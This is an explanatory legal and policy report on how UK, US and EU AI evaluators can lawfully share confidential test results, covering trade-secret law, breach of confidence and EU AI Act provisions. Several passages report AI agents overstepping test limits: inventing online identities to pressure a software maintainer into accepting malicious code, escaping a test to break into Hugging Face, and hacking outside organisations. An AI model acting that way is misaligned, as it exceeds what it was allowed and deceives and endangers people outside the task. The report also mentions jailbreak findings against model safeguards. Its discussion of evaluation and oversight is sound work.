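# How national AI safety bodies can lawfully share confidential model evaluation results

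## The evaluators, the information they hold and the legal questions

National AI safety bodies are government organisations that test advanced AI models. They mainly look for abilities that could help an attacker, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons, and for gaps in the safeguards that developers build against such use. Britain founded the first in November 2023, and other governments followed. Because a handful of companies make the most capable models, several of these bodies examine the same products, often before their public release, and each holds unpublished findings that the others may need. The law treats some of this information differently from the rest, so a government may be free to share its own opinion of a model but not the technical documents that the developer supplied.

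"AI evaluator" here means any government body that tests advanced models, whether or not it can regulate the companies that make them.

### The evaluators and their powers

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a directorate of the British science and technology department. It says it has over 100 technical staff. It cannot make a company cooperate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that it relies on the goodwill of the leading developers and that only legislation could change this. Ministers have shown little interest in such a law. Asked in Parliament in July 2025 about statutory powers for the institute, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*,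 2025). A member of the House of Lords raised the issue again in June 2026, asking for a power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and by November 2026 had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most of its agreements and joint publications date from its time as CAISI, so the text below uses that abbreviation for CAISSI as well.

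CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the task of making these agreements and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In June 2026 a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August 2026, but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for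 testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

The EU AI Office, by contrast, is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and include those behind chatbots. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office can demand documents from a developer under Article 91 of the Act, run its own evaluation of a model under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also requires the Office to protect the business secrets it obtains.

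An evaluator with more legal power does not always know more. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the code of practice developers use to show compliance lets them define which details are relevant, so a company can meet the code's requirements while disclosing little. UK AISI has no legal power, but it has had prototypes of unreleased safeguards to work on. The Office may therefore want what UK AISI knows, and a developer may have spoken freely to UK AISI because it could not fine the company.

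All three governments also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network is a forum with its own working rules and no authority over developers. Its first guidance document, completed around the time of a meeting in Seoul in 2026, covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and draw out a model's best performance in testing.

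### What the evaluators hold

Test results are one of three kinds of material that matter for sharing. They are what an evaluator learns by running a model: scores, logs of what the model did, and the staff's judgement of what they mean. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly published test results for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 steps for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 had already been released when the two bodies reported on it, but the same figures for an unreleased model would normally stay confidential.

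Incident data are records of something that went wrong during a test or in ordinary use. UK AISI has such records from a cybersecurity exercise it was running in July 2026, in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had access to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and used them to press a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Records of such incidents can include the words and account details of people who never agreed to take part in a test.

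Company disclosures, the remaining kind, are whatever a developer hands over so that the testing can go deeper. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an unusually full list of what UK AISI received for its work on biological misuse:

- prototypes of safeguard systems that the public had not seen
- versions of models with some of their guardrails removed
- internal policy guidance on what counts as biological misuse
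- the written reasoning of the internal models that monitor conversations for danger

The more important distinction for legal purposes is between company information and agency information. Company information is nonpublic material that belongs to a developer or came from one, such as documentation, safeguard designs and trade secrets. Agency information is nonpublic material that an agency produced itself, including its methods, the timing of its work, its concerns and its conclusions. An agency usually has much more freedom to share agency information than company information.

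Company information and agency information are hard to separate in practice. A company's disclosures are company information, but a test result can be both. OpenAI says that UK AISI used details of its safeguard design to find ways around those safeguards. The resulting vulnerability reports were UK AISI's own work, but anyone who read them could learn something about the design. Even an official's opinion can disclose company information. An official who says they are worried about the biological safeguards of a company's next model reveals that the model exists and is close to release. Incident data may contain company information, agency information and the personal data of outsiders, whose rights do not depend on what the company and the agency have agreed.

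### Why evaluators want to share, and why others resist

The everyday reason for sharing results is to avoid duplicated work. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with both UK AISI and CAISI, and Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes partnerships with both governments, so two teams may spend weeks on the same model and find the same things. Evaluators also have little staff or money to spare. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the EU AI Office's projected staffing inadequate for its enforcement work.

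A more serious reason to share results is that one government may know about a hazard that others do not. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. When combined with a technique for hijacking the agent, the flaws let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning about them. A flaw in a safeguard may take far longer to fix, and it endangers people wherever the product is sold. A government that has not found the flaw itself will learn about it only if the company or another government tells it.

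Published reports used to fill some of this gap. ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform. NIST lists newer guidance from the centre, including a draft open for comment until February 2027, but guidance on how to test does not replace test results. When an evaluator publishes less, its counterparts abroad depend more on confidential channels.

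Companies have good reasons to resist such sharing. A trade secret that reaches three governments can leak from any of them, and a document given voluntarily to a body without regulatory powers may reach one that can impose fines. A developer that distrusts UK AISI's discretion can stop cooperating. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic gave the institute no access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, but does not settle on a reason. Losing access is the heaviest penalty UK AISI or CAISI faces for careless sharing, and it can follow even when the sharing was lawful.

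Governments sometimes withhold access too. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, said the aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. UK AISI regained access after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) took the reversal as a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work. CAISI is also tasked with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which makes exchanging information with it awkward, particularly for the EU AI Office.

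The material itself can also be dangerous, apart from any commercial or diplomatic sensitivity. According to AISI's summary, the Canadian AI Safety Institute has argued for as much openness as possible about how evaluators test, except for test data on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber hazards and insights into defeating safeguards. This exception concerns publication. A confidential transfer to another government carries less risk, though each additional copy could be stolen.

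### Three questions for every route

An evaluator could pass material to another through company consent, a memorandum of understanding, a statute, a treaty or a classified channel. The same three questions apply to each route.

The sender may be unable to disclose the material because of a promise to the developer, a law on trade secrets or personal data, or a security classification. Each obstacle needs its own solution. For example, a developer can release an agency from a promise made to it, but cannot waive the privacy rights of another person named in a log.

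Even a well-intentioned recipient may be unable to protect confidential material, because its own law may force disclosure through a freedom-of-information request or a court order. The recipient may also pass the material to another person, agency or country, which is known as onward disclosure. This could easily happen at CAISI, where evaluators from across the US government may take part in tests. Two former officials also told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. A British official who sends CAISI a document needs to know which of these people may read it.

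One legal question is what the recipient may use a shared evaluation result for. An evaluator without regulatory powers can do little with a foreign report except repeat the tests and raise the matter with the developer, whereas the EU AI Office can open a case. A use limit, which allows the recipient to use the information only for a stated purpose, can prevent a safety warning from becoming evidence for a fine. But it can also defeat the point of the warning by barring the recipient from acting on the danger.

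A route for sharing results may resolve one legal question but not another. For example, two agencies may be legally allowed to exchange a file but have no way to keep it out of an American lawsuit.

### An invented case

The following case is invented, and it will serve to test each route. A US developer lets UK AISI test an unreleased model under a voluntary agreement with confidentiality terms. The institute finds a serious weakness: a way of wording requests that gets past the model's safeguards and draws out dangerous instructions it should refuse to give. The developer means to release the model in both the United States and the European Union. UK AISI writes a report in four parts:

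- (a) its own scores, and its judgement of how serious the weakness is
- (b) technical documents from the developer that explain how the safeguards work
- (c) logs of the test runs, which include the personal data of a third party, a person with no connection to the institute or the developer
- (d) the details that an attacker would need in order to exploit the weakness

UK AISI wants to tell CAISI and the EU AI Office before the release. The developer has not yet agreed to let anyone else see the report.

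Part (a) is mostly agency information, and part (b) is company information. Data protection law applies to part (c). Part (d) would be dangerous if the wrong people obtained it, regardless of who owns it, and it may also reveal some of part (b).

Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* includes a House of Lords exchange from June 2026 in which a member said that UK AISI had found ways around the guardrails of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their launch. The member said that Anthropic released them anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch.

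### Why antitrust and privacy agencies are a useful comparison

AI evaluators are so new that there is little record of how confidential exchanges between them turn out. Antitrust and privacy agencies have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. When two multinational companies plan to merge, authorities in Washington, Brussels and London may review the deal at the same time, each with its own documents from the two firms. When a large online service loses its customers' data, privacy regulators in many countries may investigate the same breach. These agencies have had to work out how to share information without exposing companies' secrets, and their successes and leaks are the best available evidence of how well each way of sharing works.

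The comparison is weaker in two respects. First, antitrust and privacy agencies have statutory powers, so a company that resents how an agency handled its files must still answer the next demand. A developer in the same position can refuse to work with UK AISI. Of the three AI evaluators, only the EU AI Office has powers similar to an antitrust authority's. Second, legislatures and courts settled the older agencies' secrecy rules long ago, so a merging company can find out in advance what officials may do with its documents. UK AISI and CAISI rely much more on individual agreements and on general laws that were not written for model testing.

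Protection that has proved adequate for antitrust files may be too low for part (d) of the report, which contains methods for defeating a model's safeguards. A leaked merger file can cost the companies a great deal of money, but a leaked method could help someone cause physical harm that no award of damages could undo.

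## Test results obtained by agreement with a developer

An AI evaluator that tests a model with the developer's permission must follow both its agreement with the developer and its own country's general secrecy law. An American official may disclose a company's secrets only if a law permits it. A British department may disclose information unless a statute or a duty to somebody forbids it, but it nearly always owes such a duty when it has accepted documents in confidence.

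### What is public about the agreements

CAISI signed its first agreements in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave the institute access to major new models before and after their release. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart on suggesting safety improvements to the two companies. NIST would not release the memoranda. A spokesperson cited "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024).

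MeriTalk reported in May 2026 that CAISI had since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. That month, CAISI also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST disclosed a little about these new agreements. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, the agreements allow testing in classified environments, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials from several agencies, gives regular feedback. The agreements also "support information-sharing", but NIST did not say with whom. Its 2024 announcement named UK AISI as a partner, while the 2026 one mentions no foreign body. That may mean little, since Microsoft announced a parallel agreement with UK AISI alongside its CAISI agreement.

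The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI both supplied nonpublic tools and details of their safeguards. Google DeepMind signed two memoranda in December 2025. The first is with UK AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which published it as *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025). The second is with UK AISI itself and covers basic research on safety and security (Isaac and Larter, 2025, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*). In a press notice, DSIT (2025) described its own memorandum as voluntary, not legally binding and "without prejudice to any binding agreements", so any enforceable promise of confidentiality is more likely to be in a separate contract.

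Outsiders do not know how the testing agreements define confidential information, who controls the results, how long the secrecy lasts or whether the evaluator may send anything to a foreign government. The companies must have accepted some exchange between the US and UK governments, because NIST has said that CAISI completed its evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic systems in partnership with UK AISI, and both companies wrote publicly about the work. They may have agreed to this through a standing clause in the agreements or by giving permission each time. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the US government also declined to give a nonprofit key documents on its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

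### The American ban on disclosing company secrets

The main American obstacle to sharing is the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905), a criminal statute that protects information whether a company volunteered it or had to hand it over.

The Act applies to officers and employees of the federal government and a few other groups, including private-sector employees on certain kinds of assignment to an agency. It does not apply to British or European officials. It does apply to a CAISI official who receives a report from UK AISI, because it covers information that reaches officials in the course of their work and makes no exception for information from abroad. The Act therefore gives developers some protection when UK AISI sends their secrets to CAISI, although it also makes it hard for CAISI to send such secrets to UK AISI.

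The Act protects anything that "concerns or relates to" a company's trade secrets, processes, operations, style of work or apparatus, along with various financial details. It applies whether an official learned the information from a document the company filed or through the agency's own "examination or investigation", which could easily include a model evaluation. In 1989 a federal appeals court narrowed the Act somewhat by limiting it to confidential information, which meant at least information that an official agency policy, a statute or a regulation barred officials from disclosing. A promise of confidentiality to a developer would be good evidence of such a policy.

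An official breaks the Act by publishing such information or making it known "in any manner or to any extent not authorized by law". The penalty is a fine, up to one year in prison, or both, and a convicted official must also lose their job. In 1996 Congress replaced the $1,000 limit on the fine with the general federal scale, which allows up to $100,000 for an offence of this grade.

### What "authorized by law" means

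The U.S. Supreme Court explained the exception in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). Because Chrysler sold goods to the government, it had to file reports on the make-up of its workforce and its equal employment plans. When outsiders requested some of this material under the Freedom of Information Act, a defence agency decided to release it under Labor Department disclosure rules. Chrysler sued to stop the release.

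The Court unanimously held that an agency acting officially can break the Trade Secrets Act. The government had argued that the Act was aimed at employees who leak, but on that reading anything an agency head approved would be lawful, whether or not a statute supported it. The Court also held that the Freedom of Information Act exemptions that let an agency withhold business secrets neither forbid nor authorise releasing those secrets.

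A regulation can provide the authority that the Trade Secrets Act requires only if it has the force of law. To have that force, it must affect people's rights and obligations, rest on a power that Congress granted, and have been issued through the procedure that Congress laid down, which usually means publishing a draft and inviting comments. The Labor Department's rules affected rights but did not meet the other two requirements. They rested on a presidential order against discrimination, and the Court found no sign that the statutes behind that order concerned the disclosure of business secrets. A general statute that lets department heads manage their own records did not grant the necessary power either. The department had also issued the rules without first inviting comments.

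A memorandum of understanding between CAISI and UK AISI would have the same defects. The two agencies would write it without public comment, and it would usually not bind either of them. If no statute lets CAISI disclose company secrets abroad, neither the memorandum nor an instruction from the Commerce Secretary could authorize it to do so.

Even so, CAISI arguably has enough authority already. In *Chrysler*, the Court accepted that a statute need not mention disclosure specifically, as long as a court can reasonably conclude that the power Congress granted covers the rule in question. The Justice Department built on this idea in *Applicability of Trade Secrets Act to Intra-Governmental Exchange of Regulatory Information* (1999), a legal opinion about a regulator that wanted to share confidential information on two large mortgage companies with other federal financial regulators. No statute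 expressly allowed this. The department concluded that it was enough for the disclosure to be "authorized in a general way by law", and found that general authority in the regulator's power to take necessary actions and to use other agencies' staff and information.

That opinion cites a 1979 appeals court decision, *Emerson Electric Co. v. Schlesinger*, which doubted that the Trade Secrets Act was meant to stop any transfer between federal agencies. It also cites a case from the same year in which a court let the Federal Trade Commission give trade secrets to state attorneys general, who are outside the federal government, after they gave reasonable assurances of confidentiality. This is the cited precedent closest to a foreign transfer, and CAISI could argue that a foreign agency that gives similar assurances is in the same position.

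The argument is weaker for foreign governments. The Justice Department presumed that federal agencies may share information freely because they all answer to the President, and it noted that the receiving officials would also be subject to the Trade Secrets Act. Neither is true of UK AISI. In the state attorneys general case, the court could rely on a disclosure provision in the commission's own statute. CAISI could point to NIST's founding statute, which directs NIST to cooperate with other governments on standard practices, but agreeing on how to test models is very different from handing over a company's safeguard designs. The Supreme Court in *Chrysler* also refused to treat a power to collect information as a power to disclose it. A careful CAISI lawyer would therefore not rely on a memorandum alone to share company information, although no court appears to have ruled on such a transfer.

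A developer cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act, but *Chrysler* allows it to ask a court to review the agency's decision under the general law on administrative action. The court can set aside a disclosure that the Act forbids. This helps only a developer that learns of the transfer in time. Chrysler knew because the agency had told it about the requests, and it sued on the day the documents were due to be released.

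### Results of cooperative research

Another American statute, section 3710a of title 15 of the U.S. Code, deals more directly with findings that a government laboratory and a company produce together. It lets federal laboratories sign cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), which are distinct from purchase contracts. Under a CRADA, the laboratory contributes staff, equipment or other resources, but no money, and the company contributes its own resources to a specified piece of research.

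Paragraph (c)(7) treats the company's information and the laboratory's results differently. Subparagraph (A) prohibits disclosing trade secrets and confidential commercial information that come from the company. This ban has no time limit and lacks the Trade Secrets Act's exception for disclosures "authorized by law."

Subparagraph (B) covers information that results from the research. The laboratory's director may protect a result from dissemination for up to five years after its development if it would have counted as a trade secret or as confidential commercial information had the company supplied it. The protection can include an exemption from freedom-of-information requests. A 2021 amendment allows up to 30 years in total, but only if the agency decides that the information, because of its nature (nuclear technology, for example), could reasonably need longer protection to reach commercialisation.

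Five years is enough for most test scores, because few models stay on the market that long. A method of defeating safeguards may stay dangerous for longer if it also works on later models. The 30-year extension fits such a method poorly, because the extension exists to help inventions reach the market and nobody plans to sell the method. After five years, the government would need another legal ground, such as classification, to keep the method secret.

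The five-year rule is also discretionary. The director "may" provide protections and must decide which are appropriate, so the agreement could, for example, keep a result from the public while allowing CAISI to send it to UK AISI. The statute does not itself permit that transfer, and the result might still contain company secrets that subparagraph (A) protects permanently.

It is not publicly known whether CAISI's agreements with developers are CRADAs. CAISI does use CRADAs. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces one with a nonprofit that builds software for secure computation, and NIST requires one from every participant in its Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST's announcements about OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI do not use the term. Microsoft's own announcement uses the words "cooperative research" in a heading but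 does not describe the agreement's legal form. If the developer agreements are CRADAs, disclosure of what the companies supplied is permanently banned, and the results may be protected for five years. If not, the companies depend mainly on the Trade Secrets Act and on unpublished terms.

### Contract and confidence in Britain

UK AISI's legal position depends first on whether its agreement with a developer is a binding contract. If it is, most questions depend on its wording. The contract can define confidential information broadly enough to include UK AISI's own scores, and it can ban all disclosure or allow disclosure to named governments. A developer could claim damages for a breach. In ordinary civil proceedings, an English court cannot issue an injunction against the Crown, but it can declare that a planned disclosure would be unlawful, and a department would normally respect that declaration.

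A non-binding memorandum does not free UK AISI from secrecy, because English law also protects information through the action for breach of confidence, which needs no contract. The usual statement of its elements comes from *Coco v A. N. Clark (Engineers)* (1969), a dispute over the design of a moped engine. The claimant must show that:

- the information was confidential in nature, so that it was not already public
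- the defendant received it in circumstances that created a duty of confidence
- the defendant used or disclosed it without permission, normally to the claimant's detriment

If UK AISI sent the developer's technical documents, part (b) of the report in the invented case, abroad without permission, the disclosure would easily meet all three conditions. The documents are secret, the developer supplied them on confidential terms for a test, and holding a copy in another government's files increases the risk of a leak.

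Public bodies face a related rule about purpose. In *Ingenious Media* (2016), a senior tax official had told two journalists about a company's tax affairs in a background briefing. The UK Supreme Court ruled that this breached the tax authority's duty of confidentiality, and that a general wish for good relations with the press could not justify it. A wish for good relations with CAISI would probably not justify a disclosure either. UK AISI would need to show that the transfer served the purpose for which the developer supplied the documents, or find another defence.

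The most important defence is that the public interest requires the duty of confidence to be overridden, which is harder to show than that people are curious about the information. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), the Court of Appeal let a newspaper use leaked documents that cast doubt on a police breath-testing machine, because faulty readings could lead to wrongful convictions.

Disclosure to a responsible authority is easier to defend than publication. In *W v Egdell* (1989), lawyers for a man held in a secure hospital after several killings asked a psychiatrist to examine him. The psychiatrist concluded that the man was still dangerous and sent his report to the hospital against the man's wishes. The Court of Appeal found this justified because the danger was real and the report went only to those responsible for public safety. In *Woolgar v Chief Constable of Sussex* (1999), the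 same court allowed the police to give a nursing regulator the record of a confidential interview with a nurse, because they reasonably believed that the regulator needed it to protect patients. The judges added that the police should normally tell the person concerned beforehand, so that she could challenge the disclosure in court.

These cases would give UK AISI a reasonable defence for warning CAISI about a serious weakness shortly before release, particularly if the developer refused to fix it. They are less helpful in the invented case, because the developer has not refused anything yet and UK AISI could ask. CAISI could also repeat the test without the safeguard documents, so it would be hard to argue that the public interest required sending them. A court would consider each part of the report and each recipient separately. UK AISI would have to act on its own judgement and might learn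 only afterwards that it was wrong.

### The Official Secrets Act and the missing statute

UK AISI's staff are civil servants, so they are subject to the Official Secrets Act 1989. The Act does not cover every government document. It makes certain disclosures criminal if they involve particular kinds of information, and the ones most relevant to model testing are these:

- **Defence (section 2).** This covers damaging disclosures about matters such as weapons, military planning and the armed forces' capabilities.
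- **International relations (section 3).** This includes confidential information that Britain obtained from another state or an international organisation, if its disclosure would be damaging.
- **Crime (section 4).** This covers information whose disclosure leads to an offence or would be likely to do so.

A developer's ordinary technical documents may not fit any of these. Part (d) of the report, which contains the details an attacker would need, could come under section 4. Section 3 matters more to the Americans, because a British official who leaks a confidential result that CAISI sent to UK AISI may commit a crime under it, and a court may treat the result's confidentiality as enough to show damage. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, and the House of Lords ruled in *R v Shayler* (2002) that the Act has no public-interest defence.

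The Official Secrets Act does not prevent an exchange that UK AISI has properly approved. Section 7 gives a civil servant lawful authority for a disclosure made "in accordance with his official duty", so an official whose job includes sending reports to CAISI commits no offence by sending one. A superior's approval can therefore be enough under the Act, whereas *Chrysler* makes it insufficient under US criminal law. Approval does not, however, release the department from its duty to the developer.

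Parliament has not given UK AISI its own disclosure statute. The institute can still share its own opinions, because British ministers and their departments can do many ordinary things, including talking to foreign governments, without a specific statutory power. The lack of a statute matters when the institute wants to share company information. A statutory gateway, which lets an agency pass protected information to a named type of recipient, often also provides that a permitted disclosure does not breach any duty of confidence. UK AISI has no such protection, so unless the developer consents, it must rely on the terms of its agreement or on the public-interest defence.

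Sharing by agreement also gives developers less protection against unauthorised disclosure. Statutes that let regulators share company information often make it a crime for their staff to disclose it in any other way. No such offence exists specifically for UK AISI, so a developer whose documents fall outside the Official Secrets Act must rely mostly on civil claims and its power to withdraw access.

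### Who controls a test score

Suppose the scores in part (a) of UK AISI's report show that the new wording got dangerous instructions out of the model in 70 of 100 attempts. UK AISI's staff devised the test, ran it and counted the results, but they could do so only because the developer had given them access to the secret model.

Ownership does not determine whether UK AISI may share the number. Nobody owns a fact such as "70 out of 100", though copyright protects the wording of the report that contains it. In Britain, the Crown owns the copyright when civil servants write a report as part of their duties, but it can still owe the developer a duty to keep the contents secret. In the United States, the federal government's own works have no copyright. The US statute on cooperative research has detailed rules about who gets the patent rights to an invention, but it treats other results only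 as information that the laboratory may protect.

The score is arguably company information because it describes a product that the public has not seen, and a competitor or an investor might pay to know it. The Trade Secrets Act supports this view, since it covers what an agency learns through its own examination if the information relates to a company's processes or operations. English law also supports it, because a person given confidential access cannot normally avoid the duty of confidence by recording what they saw in their own words. If evaluators could share scores freely, they could describe a secret model in great detail as long as they passed on none of the developer's own documents.

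The score is arguably agency information because UK AISI produced it. It did not exist until the agency ran the test, so the developer cannot have handed it over in confidence. Similarly, the exemption for business secrets in American freedom-of-information law is limited to information "obtained from a person". The cooperative research statute also supports this argument. Congress wrote a separate, time-limited rule for a laboratory's results, which would have been unnecessary if they already counted as information from the company. In practice, a developer that could veto the sharing of every score could also stop a government from telling its allies that a product was dangerous.

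One of the disputed documents in *Chrysler* was a report on a complaint investigation, which Chrysler had never seen. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the Trade Secrets Act covered the documents, so it did not rule on findings of this kind. A case before the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, concerned a draft report that a department had written after investigating a company. The district court had ordered the department to release a version with the exempt material removed as far as possible. That approach works for a long report that mixes a company's facts with officials' analysis, but a single score cannot be divided.

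Before release, the company has the better argument that an exact score is its information. The score comes directly from confidential access and reveals precise information about an unreleased product, and the Trade Secrets Act is broad enough to cover it. UK AISI should therefore treat the score of 70 in 100 as company information unless its agreement says otherwise. After release, the company's argument weakens quickly because anyone with access to the product can run a similar test. The argument remains strong if UK AISI tested a version with its safeguards removed, or if the test depended on the developer's documents.

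UK AISI's judgement of how serious the weakness is more plausibly counts as agency information, provided that the institute can express it without the figures. For example, it could tell CAISI that it has serious concerns about the model's safeguards and recommend a test. If CAISI already has the model under its own agreement with the developer, it would learn very little new about the product. The EU AI Office might not know that the model exists, and if so, the same message would disclose the developer's plans.

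## Incident reports and disclosures required by law

A law that requires a company to disclose information usually also determines who receives it, how the authority must protect it, and what the authority may use it for. The company cannot negotiate who will see the information before handing it over. It gains legal protection that a voluntary agreement might lack, but it cannot withdraw its cooperation. A law that names the permitted recipients may exclude foreign AI evaluators.

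### What the EU AI Office can demand

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request the documents that the Act obliges developers of general-purpose models to keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The EU AI Office may hold informal talks with the developer before sending a request.

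Article 92 lets the Office test a model itself if the documents do not show whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a "systemic risk", which broadly means a risk of large-scale harm. The Commission can demand technical access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

The Office soon began using these powers. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that it is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU Readies First AI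 Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026).

The companies may have a defence, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Constantin reports that lawyers think this exclusion puts the incidents outside the Office's authority. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as deliberate testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An accidental escape onto the internet does not fit that definition well.

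The same uncertainty affects the hypothetical case, because the developer has not yet released its model. Once the model is on sale in the EU, a warning from UK AISI about the safeguards, even without details, would be enough to prompt the Office to request the developer's technical documents under Article 91. The Office could then repeat the test under Article 92.

The developer itself might have to send UK AISI's findings to the Office. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise to send the Office a safety report on each of their most capable models, normally by the time of release. They must include any available reports from independent outside evaluators, as far as their confidentiality obligations allow. UK AISI could make this easier by permitting such disclosure in its agreements with developers.

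### Serious incidents in the EU

Developers of the most capable models must also report some events without being asked. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55(1)(c), which requires them to tell the Office about serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The definition, as DLA Piper (2025) sets it out, covers events that directly or indirectly lead to:

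- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The code of practice sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay", which run from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must make an initial report within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for the other harms. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The code is voluntary, but a developer that has not signed it must still meet the Act's general requirement. The Commission published a template for the reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European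 Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

The code sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention them. This gap mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, doubt that the break-in met the definition, since it caused none of the listed harms. They note that Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but is not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report the break-in, but that the duty may not cover similar incidents in future.

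A weakness that an evaluator finds in a test, like the one in the hypothetical case, is not a serious incident under any of these readings because it has not harmed anyone. UK AISI therefore cannot assume that the EU AI Office will learn about it through an incident report.

### Article 78 and foreign evaluators

Article 55 makes any information the Office obtains through it, including trade secrets, subject to the confidentiality rules in Article 78. Article 78 applies to the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act, so a British specialist whom the Commission appointed to test a model could not report the results to the UK government. It also requires authorities to secure the data they collect and delete it when they no longer need it.

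The rules protect more than company information. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists trade secrets alongside the effective enforcement of the Act, national security and the integrity of legal proceedings. The Office might therefore have to keep its plans for an investigation secret even if they contained no information from the developer.

Article 78(5) is the Act's legal basis for sharing confidential information with other countries. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78* contains several conditions, and UK AISI and CAISI would have difficulty meeting at least two of them.

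The Commission and member states "may exchange" confidential information but are not obliged to, so a foreign government cannot insist on receiving any. The provision does not require the developer's consent or exclude trade secrets.

The Act allows an exchange only "where necessary" but does not specify for what purpose. The safest reading is that the exchange must be necessary for the Commission's work under the Act. EU law generally treats a measure as unnecessary if a less intrusive one would work as well. If UK AISI already had the model and could repeat a test after a short warning, the Office would struggle to justify also sending the developer's safeguard designs.

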